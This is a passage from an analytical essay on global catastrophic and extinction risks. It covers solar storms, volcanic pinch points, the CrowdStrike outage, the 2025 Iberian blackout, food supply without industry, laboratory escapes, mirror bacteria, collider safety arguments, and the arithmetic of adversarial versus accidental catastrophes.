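Very few large storms have occurred since measurements began, so the estimate depends heavily on how quickly the chosen curve falls beyond the data. Even by the lowest estimate, such a storm is far more likely this century than a large asteroid impact.

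The dispute over transformers matters more. If the voltage collapses quickly, the grid switches itself off, most of the transformers survive, and engineers can restart it within hours or days. If the grid stays on while its transformers overheat, many could burn out. Large transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to make, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). In 2010, the engineer John Kappenman estimated that an extreme storm could put more than 300 large American transformers at risk. The North American grid regulator replied in 2012 that the most likely outcome was voltage collapse, not widespread transformer failure. Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering expected a Carrington-sized storm to damage about 13 British transformers.

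Experience so far supports the regulator's view. The 1989 storm ruined a large transformer in New Jersey, but the blackout in Quebec came from equipment switching off. The May 2024 storm, the strongest in about twenty years, did no serious damage to grids. Operators usually have many hours of warning, and Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Place to Hide?* that a grid is much less likely to be damaged if it is switched off. The places they list as most exposed are mainly northern, including Canada, Scandinavia and Russia, but New Zealand and Tasmania are also on the list.

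A worse storm is still possible. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, cites evidence of two storms in the past 2,000 years that were much more intense than any that modern society has endured. That evidence comes from traces of high-energy particles, so it is a poor guide to how much current such a storm would drive through a grid. Jehn and colleagues found estimates of the harm from a severe storm that range from a big but manageable disruption to the loss of 10 to 15% of the world economy. The upper end would exceed the $10 trillion threshold that some researchers use to define a global catastrophe.

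### Moderate eruptions in the wrong place

Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2024) argue in *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions*, a reprint of their 2021 paper on pinch points, that an eruption's location can matter more than its size. They compare the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines with the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland. Pinatubo's eruption was the second-largest of the twentieth century and cost about 740 million dollars in 2021 money. Eyjafjallajökull's had about a hundredth of the force but cost the world economy 5 billion dollars, because its ash closed European airspace.

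They identify seven pinch points, among them:

- the Strait of Malacca in South-East Asia, which carries 40% of world trade
- the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, where at least 17 submarine cables run
- northern Taiwan, where ash could close a port and cut the power supply that the chipmaker TSMC depends on (it made over 90% of the most advanced chips when they wrote)
- the Mediterranean, where a tsunami could damage cables and ports and disrupt the Suez Canal

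In 2006, an earthquake set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables in the Luzon Strait. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and eleven ships took 49 days to complete the repairs. The damage seriously disrupted banks and businesses, but it was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Repairs after an eruption might be harder. *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* (2025) warns that an eruption's later effects can damage repaired infrastructure again, months or even years afterwards.

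The largest loss that Mani and colleagues report is from a modelled major eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle, that closes airspace over the northern United States and parts of Canada. The eruption cuts world output by up to 7.63 trillion dollars over five years. That is less than 2% of what the world would produce in that time and falls short of the 10-trillion-dollar threshold. Such an eruption would probably kill people on a global scale only if it coincided with another crisis or led governments to ban exports.

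### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The file used 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system to catch attackers early, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed did so again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair a large number of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix put the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at 5.4 billion dollars.

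Every affected computer received the same faulty file directly from CrowdStrike, not from another computer as with a virus, so having a thousand computers offered no more protection than having one. CrowdStrike could have avoided most of the damage by sending the file to a small group of customers first, and it promised to do so in future.

Most of the machines were working again within about a week, because the hardware was intact and people still had electricity, telephones and transport. A similar error in the software that controls power stations could be much worse. Engineers might still be able to run the grid by hand, as Ukraine's did after Russian attacks disrupted their digital systems. But Jehn and colleagues note that more modern grids are less likely to have this option.

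### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity, which affected more than 50 million people. The Spanish government and an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated and found no sign of a cyberattack. The panel called the outage the first blackout in Europe caused by a cascade of excessively high voltage.

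Grid voltage has to stay within limits. Power lines that carry little current tend to raise it, and some power stations are supposed to lower it by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. On that day, few of these stations were running, and some absorbed less than the rules required. In the half-hour before the collapse, operators also had to dampen two swings in the flow of power across the European grid. These measures worked but also raised the voltage in Spain.

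Then a few generating sites in southern Spain disconnected. In about twenty seconds the country lost around 2.5 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of its demand. Those sites no longer helped to hold the voltage down, and less current flowed through the lines, so the voltage rose further. This caused more generators to disconnect to prevent damage. The collapse took less than half a minute, too fast for anyone to stop it by hand.

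Jehn and colleagues cite the blackout as an example of how a highly interconnected grid can be a vulnerability. The investigation's findings give this only limited support. The decisive failures happened inside Spain, the lines to France disconnected before the collapse could spread much further, and electricity from France and Morocco then helped restart the Spanish grid. Power was back across Portugal's transmission network shortly after midnight and across Spain's by about four in the morning.

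A year is about 550 times as long as that blackout. Spain and Portugal also had intact equipment and neighbours with working grids, but engineers might have neither in a blackout across several continents.

### A year without electricity

Water would be one of the first things to fail. Most cities need electric pumps to fill their tanks and maintain pressure, and once the tanks are empty, people cannot drink from the tap or flush a toilet. Sewage treatment stops too, so diseases such as cholera could return. Hospitals and telephone networks have batteries and generators, but most keep only enough fuel for hours or days.

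There would still be plenty of fuel in storage. Moersdorf and colleagues put the world's above-ground stocks at the equivalent of 319 million tonnes of oil, including 147 million of diesel. Farming uses about 111 million tonnes a year, so the diesel could keep tractors running for over a year if farmers got nearly all of it. But refineries would be idle, petrol pumps need electricity, and lorries, ambulances and generators would compete for the same diesel. Engineers also need long-distance communications to restart a grid, and those would be failing.

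Industrial production might fall by a larger share than the power supply, because factories that still have power may depend on suppliers that have lost it. Jehn and colleagues mention wartime Japan, where the loss of around 30% of industrial capacity cut production by around 80%.

The effect on food depends on how long the power is off. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (2024), Blouin, Herwix and colleagues modelled the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce together, and checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They found that there could be a famine if most of the continental United States took a year to recover. The trigger they modelled was a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which can damage electronics over a very wide area, but a storm that destroyed enough transformers could leave people without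 power for just as long.

### Feeding people without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far harvests would fall if industry stopped everywhere. They related current yields worldwide to farmers' use of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil, and then modelled the loss of those inputs. In the first year of their scenario, farmers still have fuel and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. After that, they have only hand tools, draught animals and manure.

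| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields in parts of central Europe could fall by up to 75%. African yields fall by only about 26% on average, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs. The model leaves out improved seed varieties for lack of data, so the real losses would probably be larger.

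The formula used earlier for nuclear winter gives a rough estimate of how many people these losses would leave without food. If the supply of all food falls by 35 to 48% and nothing else changes, about 62 to 78% of the population could be fed, and 1.8 to 3.1 billion people would have no food. People could reduce that number by eating crops that are now fed to animals.

Cole and colleagues argue that everyone could eat even with a worse harvest, 60% below today's, which is their estimate of pre-industrial yields. They assume that people stop giving edible crops to livestock and biofuel plants, and waste half as much food. The harvest would then meet 115% of human needs. Legumes would put nitrogen back into the soil, and the world already has more than enough cattle to pull ploughs.

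But the food would be in the wrong places. By their figures, North America would grow 5,500 kilocalories per person per day, Europe 1,300 and Africa 1,800. One remedy they consider is moving 440 million people between continents, nearly all of them to North America, in wind-powered ships. They think other foods, such as edible material from crop waste, would probably make this unnecessary.

Cole and colleagues deliberately leave out economics and politics, so their result shows what is physically possible. They estimate the world has about four months of stored food. In that time, governments without normal communications would have to ration food, stop farmers from slaughtering the animals needed for ploughing, and get city dwellers to the farms. Moersdorf and colleagues also assume that enough transport survives to deliver supplies to farmers and food to everyone else. If it does not, a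 city could starve while there is grain a few hundred kilometres away. Billions of people could therefore conceivably die even though the land could feed everyone, many of them from thirst and disease before the first poor harvest.

### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think that researchers pay too much attention to spectacular events and too little to the weaknesses that let small ones do great harm. Their full equation for risk multiplies hazard and vulnerability by a third factor, exposure:

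existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Exposure is how a hazard reaches a vulnerability. A strong earthquake is dangerous only where buildings can collapse (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure).

Liu and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities to ordinary decisions. National grids are centralised and much alike, and farmers across the world grow the same few staple crops. Competition encourages this, since a firm that pays for spare capacity has higher costs than its rivals. Some weaknesses are intentional, such as software flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret for their own use. They also warn that removing one hazard can create a false sense of security, because a society that has prevented a pandemic may be just as fragile when something else goes wrong.

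The four cases above support much of this argument. The CrowdStrike file was a trivial hazard, and nearly all the damage came from the number of important machines that accepted it at once. Reducing vulnerability also helps against causes nobody has predicted. Spare transformers, hand pumps and stored food are useful whether a storm, a software error or an attack cuts off the power.

The argument is less convincing about extinction. Liu and colleagues rely on the history of civilisations that collapsed after small shocks, but those collapses left survivors. They reply that earlier civilisations were separate, whereas today's are connected, so a collapse could now be global. But a global collapse could still leave survivors, and Liu and colleagues do not describe how a minor fault would kill the last of them. They also write about existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's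 potential, and a small shock could plausibly cause that without killing everyone.

### Who could live without the grid?

Several hundred million people already live without electricity at home. Jehn and colleagues expect regions that use little fertiliser or pesticide to produce about as much food after infrastructure collapses as they do today. Many farmers there would still suffer from a lack of medicines, tools and imported food, and perhaps from hungry people arriving from the cities. But they know how to grow food by hand, and they live on several continents. Even industrial countries would still have growing crops and flowing rivers.

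An abrupt loss of sunlight would directly shrink harvests, so it would threaten subsistence farmers too. A blackout would do the most harm to people who depend most on machines. The worst local damage might come from nuclear power stations, which need cooling long after they shut down. If their backup generators ran out of fuel, some stations could release radioactive material, as Fukushima did, and make the surrounding region dangerous, but the contamination would not reach every farming community.

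Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh takes a similar view in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Most of the catastrophes he reviews are unlikely to end the species on their own. He cites Rees's warning that a failure of power and food supply chains would quickly make cities uninhabitable, and adds that a civilisation weakened by one disaster may be less resilient to the next. According to Existential Crunch, he regards this kind of cascade as the more likely cause of extinction.

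A loss of infrastructure could kill more people than any event in history, but it would need a further cause to kill everyone. For instance, a pandemic might arrive when no laboratory could make a vaccine, or the survivors might fail to rebuild and die out centuries later in a natural disaster. In the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. A long blackout on its own has a very small e, but it would raise e for any other catastrophe that struck before people restored power.

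## Could a laboratory accident reach everyone?

A laboratory accident is the hardest case for the view that accidents always leave survivors. A nuclear winter would probably leave people alive in New Zealand, and a worldwide blackout would do least harm to farmers who already work without electricity. People survive these catastrophes because the damage is uneven. But pathogens copy themselves, and physicists have had to ask whether an experiment could start a reaction that converts all the matter around it. Either process could reach a remote island without anyone planning it, as long as it kept spreading.

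### What has escaped so far

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the early 1990s and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak did not spread beyond those exposed to the spores.

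The influenza of 1977 spread around the world. It belonged to a type that had vanished twenty years earlier, and its genes were nearly identical to those of strains from about 1950. Influenza normally changes every year, so this virus had probably been frozen for decades. It may have escaped from a laboratory, or researchers may have used a live virus in a vaccine trial without weakening it enough. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied a laboratory accident, and nobody has settled the question. A common estimate is that the virus killed 700,000 people, about a fourteenth of the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe. Most older people already had some immunity.

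Other escapes did much less harm. Smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed one woman in 1978. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and nine people fell ill before doctors stopped the outbreak. Scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, and the higher death estimates are right, a laboratory accident has already caused a global catastrophe by the lowest threshold.

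### Why pandemics usually leave survivors

An epidemic tends to run out of people to infect. Suppose each infected person would pass the disease to R others if nobody were immune, and that people mix at random. The share of people who never catch it, s, then satisfies

s = e^(−R(1 − s))

If R is 3, about 6% of people escape infection, which is roughly 490 million of today's 8.2 billion. Even if R is 10, about 370,000 people escape. As more people recover or die, the infected meet fewer people who can still catch the disease, so it dies out before reaching everybody. Real people don't mix at random, and those who live far from others are more likely to escape than the formula implies.

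Many people who catch a disease survive it. If a pathogen infected everyone and killed 99% of them, 82 million people would be left. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but people almost never give it to each other. A disease that kills quickly also gives its victims less time to infect others, and frightened people stay at home. Deadly diseases therefore tend to spread less, but there are exceptions. Untreated HIV usually kills, but people can pass it on for years before they die.

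Isolation can protect a population from a pandemic even without modern medicine. In 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away and nobody there died of influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. A modified pathogen might be deadlier or more contagious than a natural one, whether someone released it by accident or on purpose, but to cause extinction it would still have to reach every isolated population.

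The history of other species is only partly reassuring. Smith and colleagues found in 2009 that disease had contributed to 3.7% of the known extinctions since 1500. But disease can come close to wiping out a population. Epidemics, together with war and famine, killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

All this assumes that people catch the disease only from each other. If it can also live in soil, water and wild animals, people who escape the epidemic can still catch it afterwards, so a refuge has to keep it out indefinitely.

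### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, so we can't use humanity's long survival to put an upper limit on this risk.

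In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create such an organism (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had hoped to make one themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

Their main worry is that the immune system may not recognise mirror bacteria. Immune cells identify invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and the molecules of mirror bacteria are reversed. In experiments, mirror proteins were hard to cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria get through small breaks in the skin and gut all the time, and a healthy body normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed their host, even without being adapted to humans.

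The same weakness might affect other animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues say that plant immunity is less well studied but seems to have similar limitations. People who avoided infection would still need crops and livestock to survive. Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators limit the growth of ordinary bacteria, but many of these viruses and predators might be unable to infect or digest a mirror bacterium. It could then spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people from the environment.

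Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". That is a weaker claim than saying they could cause extinction, since some hosts might resist the bacteria and some environments might not suit them. In the worst case, though, mirror bacteria would come much closer than an ordinary pandemic to being a ubiquity risk, a threat present everywhere people could live.

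Good containment would not remove the danger. Laboratories could make the bacteria depend on a substance that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might cause that safeguard to fail. Accidents happen fairly regularly even in high-containment laboratories. Once someone had made bacteria with the safeguard, other people could also make them without it.

Nobody can make mirror life yet. Scientists have not built even an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts, and they cannot make mirror versions of all the parts. Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away, and two of them wrote in Think Global Health that it could arrive within 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range.

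### Dissent, and what governments have done

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger is exaggerated. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports his point that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, so they should work on mirror bacteria, and he believes chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than drug-resistant pathogens.

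Another objection is that mirror bacteria would find less to eat, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls this a metabolic disadvantage, and it would probably slow them down. But some ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions could presumably do the same.

Perrin's argument about antibiotics is reassuring about hospital patients but much less so about forests, fisheries and wheat fields, because nobody could treat a whole ecosystem. His evidence on immune responses matters more, because if it holds for whole bacteria, the worst scenario becomes much less plausible. Researchers can test much of this with individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments.

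The benefits of creating mirror bacteria are small. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without the bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, who worked on the 2024 warning and runs a company that studies mirror proteins, says the debate is easier than most because the useful molecules are separate from the dangerous organisms. The difficulty is deciding which steps from mirror molecules towards mirror bacteria to forbid. He wants the limit set well short of a living organism, so that a small violation would not be a disaster.

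Scientists have mostly agreed to stop trying to create mirror life. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). By 2025, scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still aimed to create them. That February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement at Asilomar in California that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

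Official action has been slower. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's research funding agency has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could enable more people to create mirror life. According to United Nations University's summary, the board's brief calls for clear "red lines" and a dedicated global forum.

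In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) see a rare chance to act against mirror life before it exists. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work openly with China, because secrecy would not last and could start the competition it was meant to prevent. That seems right, since a mirror bacterium would be as dangerous to the country that made it as to any other. But a voluntary halt depends on everyone continuing to agree, perhaps for decades, while the work gets easier.

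### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked through the physics and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction. They did not put a number on the risk, but they noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and recommended more research.

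In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided not to proceed if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cannot see how any calculation could have produced that figure. The physicist Hans Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But if Compton believed the figure, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people.

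The atmosphere did not ignite, but Los Alamos made a serious mistake with a later bomb, even though its designers were excellent physicists who knew that lives depended on their calculations. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

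### Colliders, strangelets and the vacuum

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Beforehand, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. For a strangelet to be dangerous, this kind of matter would have to be stable, the collider would have to make a negatively charged piece of it, and the piece would have to survive long enough to settle in ordinary matter. It would then attract atomic nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists reject the early steps of this sequence.

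The other fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision pushed one tiny region into a lower state, a bubble of the new vacuum would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Bunkers, islands and a colony on Mars would offer no protection.

The main reply is the cosmic-ray argument, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees used against vacuum decay in 1983. Fast particles from space constantly collide with the Moon, the planets and each other, many with far more energy than any collider can give them. If such collisions were dangerous, they would have destroyed the Moon or many of the visible stars by now.

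For strangelets, the comparison is less direct. A cosmic ray strikes stationary matter, so anything it produces flies on at high speed and might break up. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can produce a slow strangelet. Two groups of physicists tried to allow for this difference. Busza and colleagues relied on the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years. Dar and colleagues considered collisions in open space, whose products would slow down and end up inside new stars. Dangerous strangelets would make those stars explode, so the number of observed supernovae limits how many such strangelets there can be.

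| Argument | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, if the Earth's destruction is slow | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

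Kent got the figure of 120 by multiplying the limit of 2 in 100 million by a world population of 6 billion. He argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so nobody should call that limit reassuring by itself. Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent has the better argument, because comparing risks of different sizes requires weighing probability against harm, and his method counts only people alive today.

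Dar and colleagues also wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If each carried a risk of 2 in 100 million, the chance that one of them would destroy the Earth would be 63%. Busza and colleagues originally wrote that even a limit on the risk as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed such remarks and refined the calculation, but Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the original version in 2003.

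Kent derived a much stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim for less than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. Scaling this limit up to the whole population gives about 1 in 10^15 a year. He admits that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit. Others suggested accepting any risk smaller than that of a giant asteroid impact, but the existence of a natural risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

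He also stresses that all these figures are upper limits. They are consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current physics implies.

### When the argument may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) identified a problem with any very small risk estimate. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but people want to know the overall probability, which also depends on the chance that the argument is flawed.

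Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A).

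The main limit that Dar and colleagues published for the risk is 2 in 100 million. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument for it. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. That is 150,000 times the risk, if the published limit is treated as an estimate.

The result now depends on how likely a disaster is if the argument fails. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000:

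P(X) = (0.00000002 × 0.997) + (0.001 × 0.003) ≈ 0.000003

That is 3 in a million, about 150 times the published limit, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the probability of a disaster when the argument fails is only one in a million, the total is about 2.3 in 100 million and the correction makes little difference. The second term is larger than the first whenever that probability exceeds about 1 in 150,000. The method's weakest point is that nobody knows how to estimate this probability well.

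An error rate of 0.3% is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes for more than thirty years. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the RHIC safety case, which did not account for the observer selection effect that makes the Earth's survival weak evidence of safety. They corrected for this using the rate at which planets form and found a risk below 1 in 10^12 a year, but the collider had already been running for five years.

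The extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Some people object that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof of safety is perfect. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism for disaster, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world. This reply works for pencils, but it is less clear how plausible a mechanism must be before a fear deserves investigation.

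An even lower estimate of the risk is not more reassuring. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 1 in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider, RHIC's more powerful successor near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that someone made a mistake in reaching that figure is far greater.

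Independent arguments make a safety case stronger. Giddings and Mangano (2008) offered three for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, those that cosmic rays produce should carry an electric charge and get stuck inside the Earth, and would already have destroyed it if they were dangerous. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. The arguments share some physics, so the real figure is higher, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

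The correction makes little difference unless the estimated risk is tiny, and nobody has calculated a tiny probability for mirror bacteria. A collider could destroy the Earth only if physicists are badly wrong about well-tested theories, whereas mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe if someone builds them and Adamala and colleagues are broadly right about immunity and ecology.

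## What can an intelligent adversary do that an accident cannot?

An adversary could go to a remote island on purpose, whereas a mirror bacterium would get there only if it kept multiplying and nothing stopped it. An adversary could also notice that its plan was failing and change the plan, which no asteroid or faulty computer chip can do. But an adversary needs a plan, and long plans usually go wrong.

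### The argument from plan length

Suppose a plan has k steps, all of them necessary, and each step succeeds with chance s whatever happens in the others. Then

P(plan succeeds) = s^k

The best argument that simple accidents are the greater danger is that an adversary has to succeed at many steps. Anyone who wanted to kill every human being would have to obtain the means, keep them secret, use them, overcome the response and find the survivors. A plan with six such steps, each with an even chance of success, would work 1.6% of the time. An accident doesn't need a plan and can have a trivial cause, such as sunlight on a cloud setting off a false missile alarm.

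The reply is that s depends on who carries out the plan. An intelligent agent can rehearse, look for mistakes and correct them, and a modest improvement at each step makes a huge difference to the whole:

| Chance of success at each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

An agent may also try again after failing. If each step of the six-step plan has a 50% chance of success, someone who can only repeat the whole plan needs about 44 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who can try each step up to three times has an 87.5% chance of completing each step and a 45% chance of completing the plan. Retrying single steps works only if the agent can tell which step failed and the failure does no lasting damage.

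An intelligent adversary learns from its earlier attempts, and so do the people defending against it. Accidents also have repeated chances to happen. NORAD, for example, dealt with dozens of first-stage false alarms every year, but only the officers handling them could learn from them.

The argument also goes wrong if it uses an average s for groups that differ in skill. Suppose half of all groups succeed at 90% of steps and the other half at 10%. Using the 50% average gives a six-step plan a 1.6% chance of success. But the skilled groups succeed 53% of the time and the others almost never, so the overall rate is 27%. The failures of unskilled groups are therefore weak evidence about what a skilled one could do.

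### The last survivors

The advantage of trying again is greatest at the end of a catastrophe, when only scattered groups are left. Suppose, as an invented example, that people live in 100 separate groups and a deadly event has a 0.9 chance of reaching each one, independently of the others. On average it misses ten groups, and the chance that it misses none is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

An adversary can return to the groups it missed. If it again has a 90% chance of reaching each of them, each group has a 1% chance of escaping both passes, and the chance that none of 100 groups escapes is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

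| Passes | Groups that escape, on average | Chance that none escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 90% |

This is the arithmetic behind what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call agency risk.

However, this result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, and in real catastrophes they often aren't. Darkness after an asteroid impact reaches every group at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it outlasts everybody's food, and that otherwise the groups' fates are independent, as before. The chance that nobody survives is then slightly over 1 in 1,000, nearly 40 times as high as 1 in 38,000, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. An accident of this kind could kill everyone without a second attack on the survivors. Few known accidents come close to doing so, though. Even in the worst simulated nuclear winter, Australia could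 still grow enough wheat to feed itself.

The assumption is just as doubtful for the agent's later passes. The groups it missed are likely to be the best hidden or the hardest to reach, and they now know something is hunting them. If the agent's chance of reaching a group falls from 90% on the first pass to 50% on the second and 20% on the third, 4% of groups escape all three. The chance that none escapes is then 0.96^100, or 1.7%, instead of 90%. A group the agent has never heard of may escape no matter how many passes the agent makes.

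The agent can learn too, so much depends on who learns faster. A single agent can apply what it learned from one group to the next, while scattered groups may be unable to warn each other. But the agent has to find every group, since the species needs only one that is large enough to rebuild.

### Random failures and targeted attacks

An adversary who wants a catastrophe rather than extinction doesn't have to reach everyone and can choose the places where a given effort does the most damage. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) measured how much this choice matters.

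They compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, links join pairs of nodes at random, so most nodes have about the same number of links. The second grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a few hubs with a very large number of links and many nodes with very few. The share of nodes with k links falls roughly as 1/k³, so nodes with ten times as many links are about a thousand times rarer. Networks whose links follow a power law like this are called scale-free.

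Albert and colleagues then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected. They measured the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of nodes at random did not change this average, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the evenly linked network, it hardly mattered which nodes they removed.

They also recorded when each network fell apart into small fragments, and repeated the tests on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and a sample of the web with 325,729 pages:

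| Network | Random removal | Removal of the best connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly linked model | Falls apart at about 28% | About the same |
| Scale-free model | Shrinks slowly, with no clear break | Falls apart at about 18% |
| Internet map | Holds together at high rates of removal | Falls apart at about 3% |
| Web sample | Holds together at high rates of removal | Falls apart at 6.7% |

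On the Internet map, 3% is fewer than 200 nodes, and random failures would almost never hit the right ones. In the paper's example of a small scale-free network, five of the 130 nodes connect directly to more than 60% of the network. Five random failures would hit those five about once in 286 million tries.

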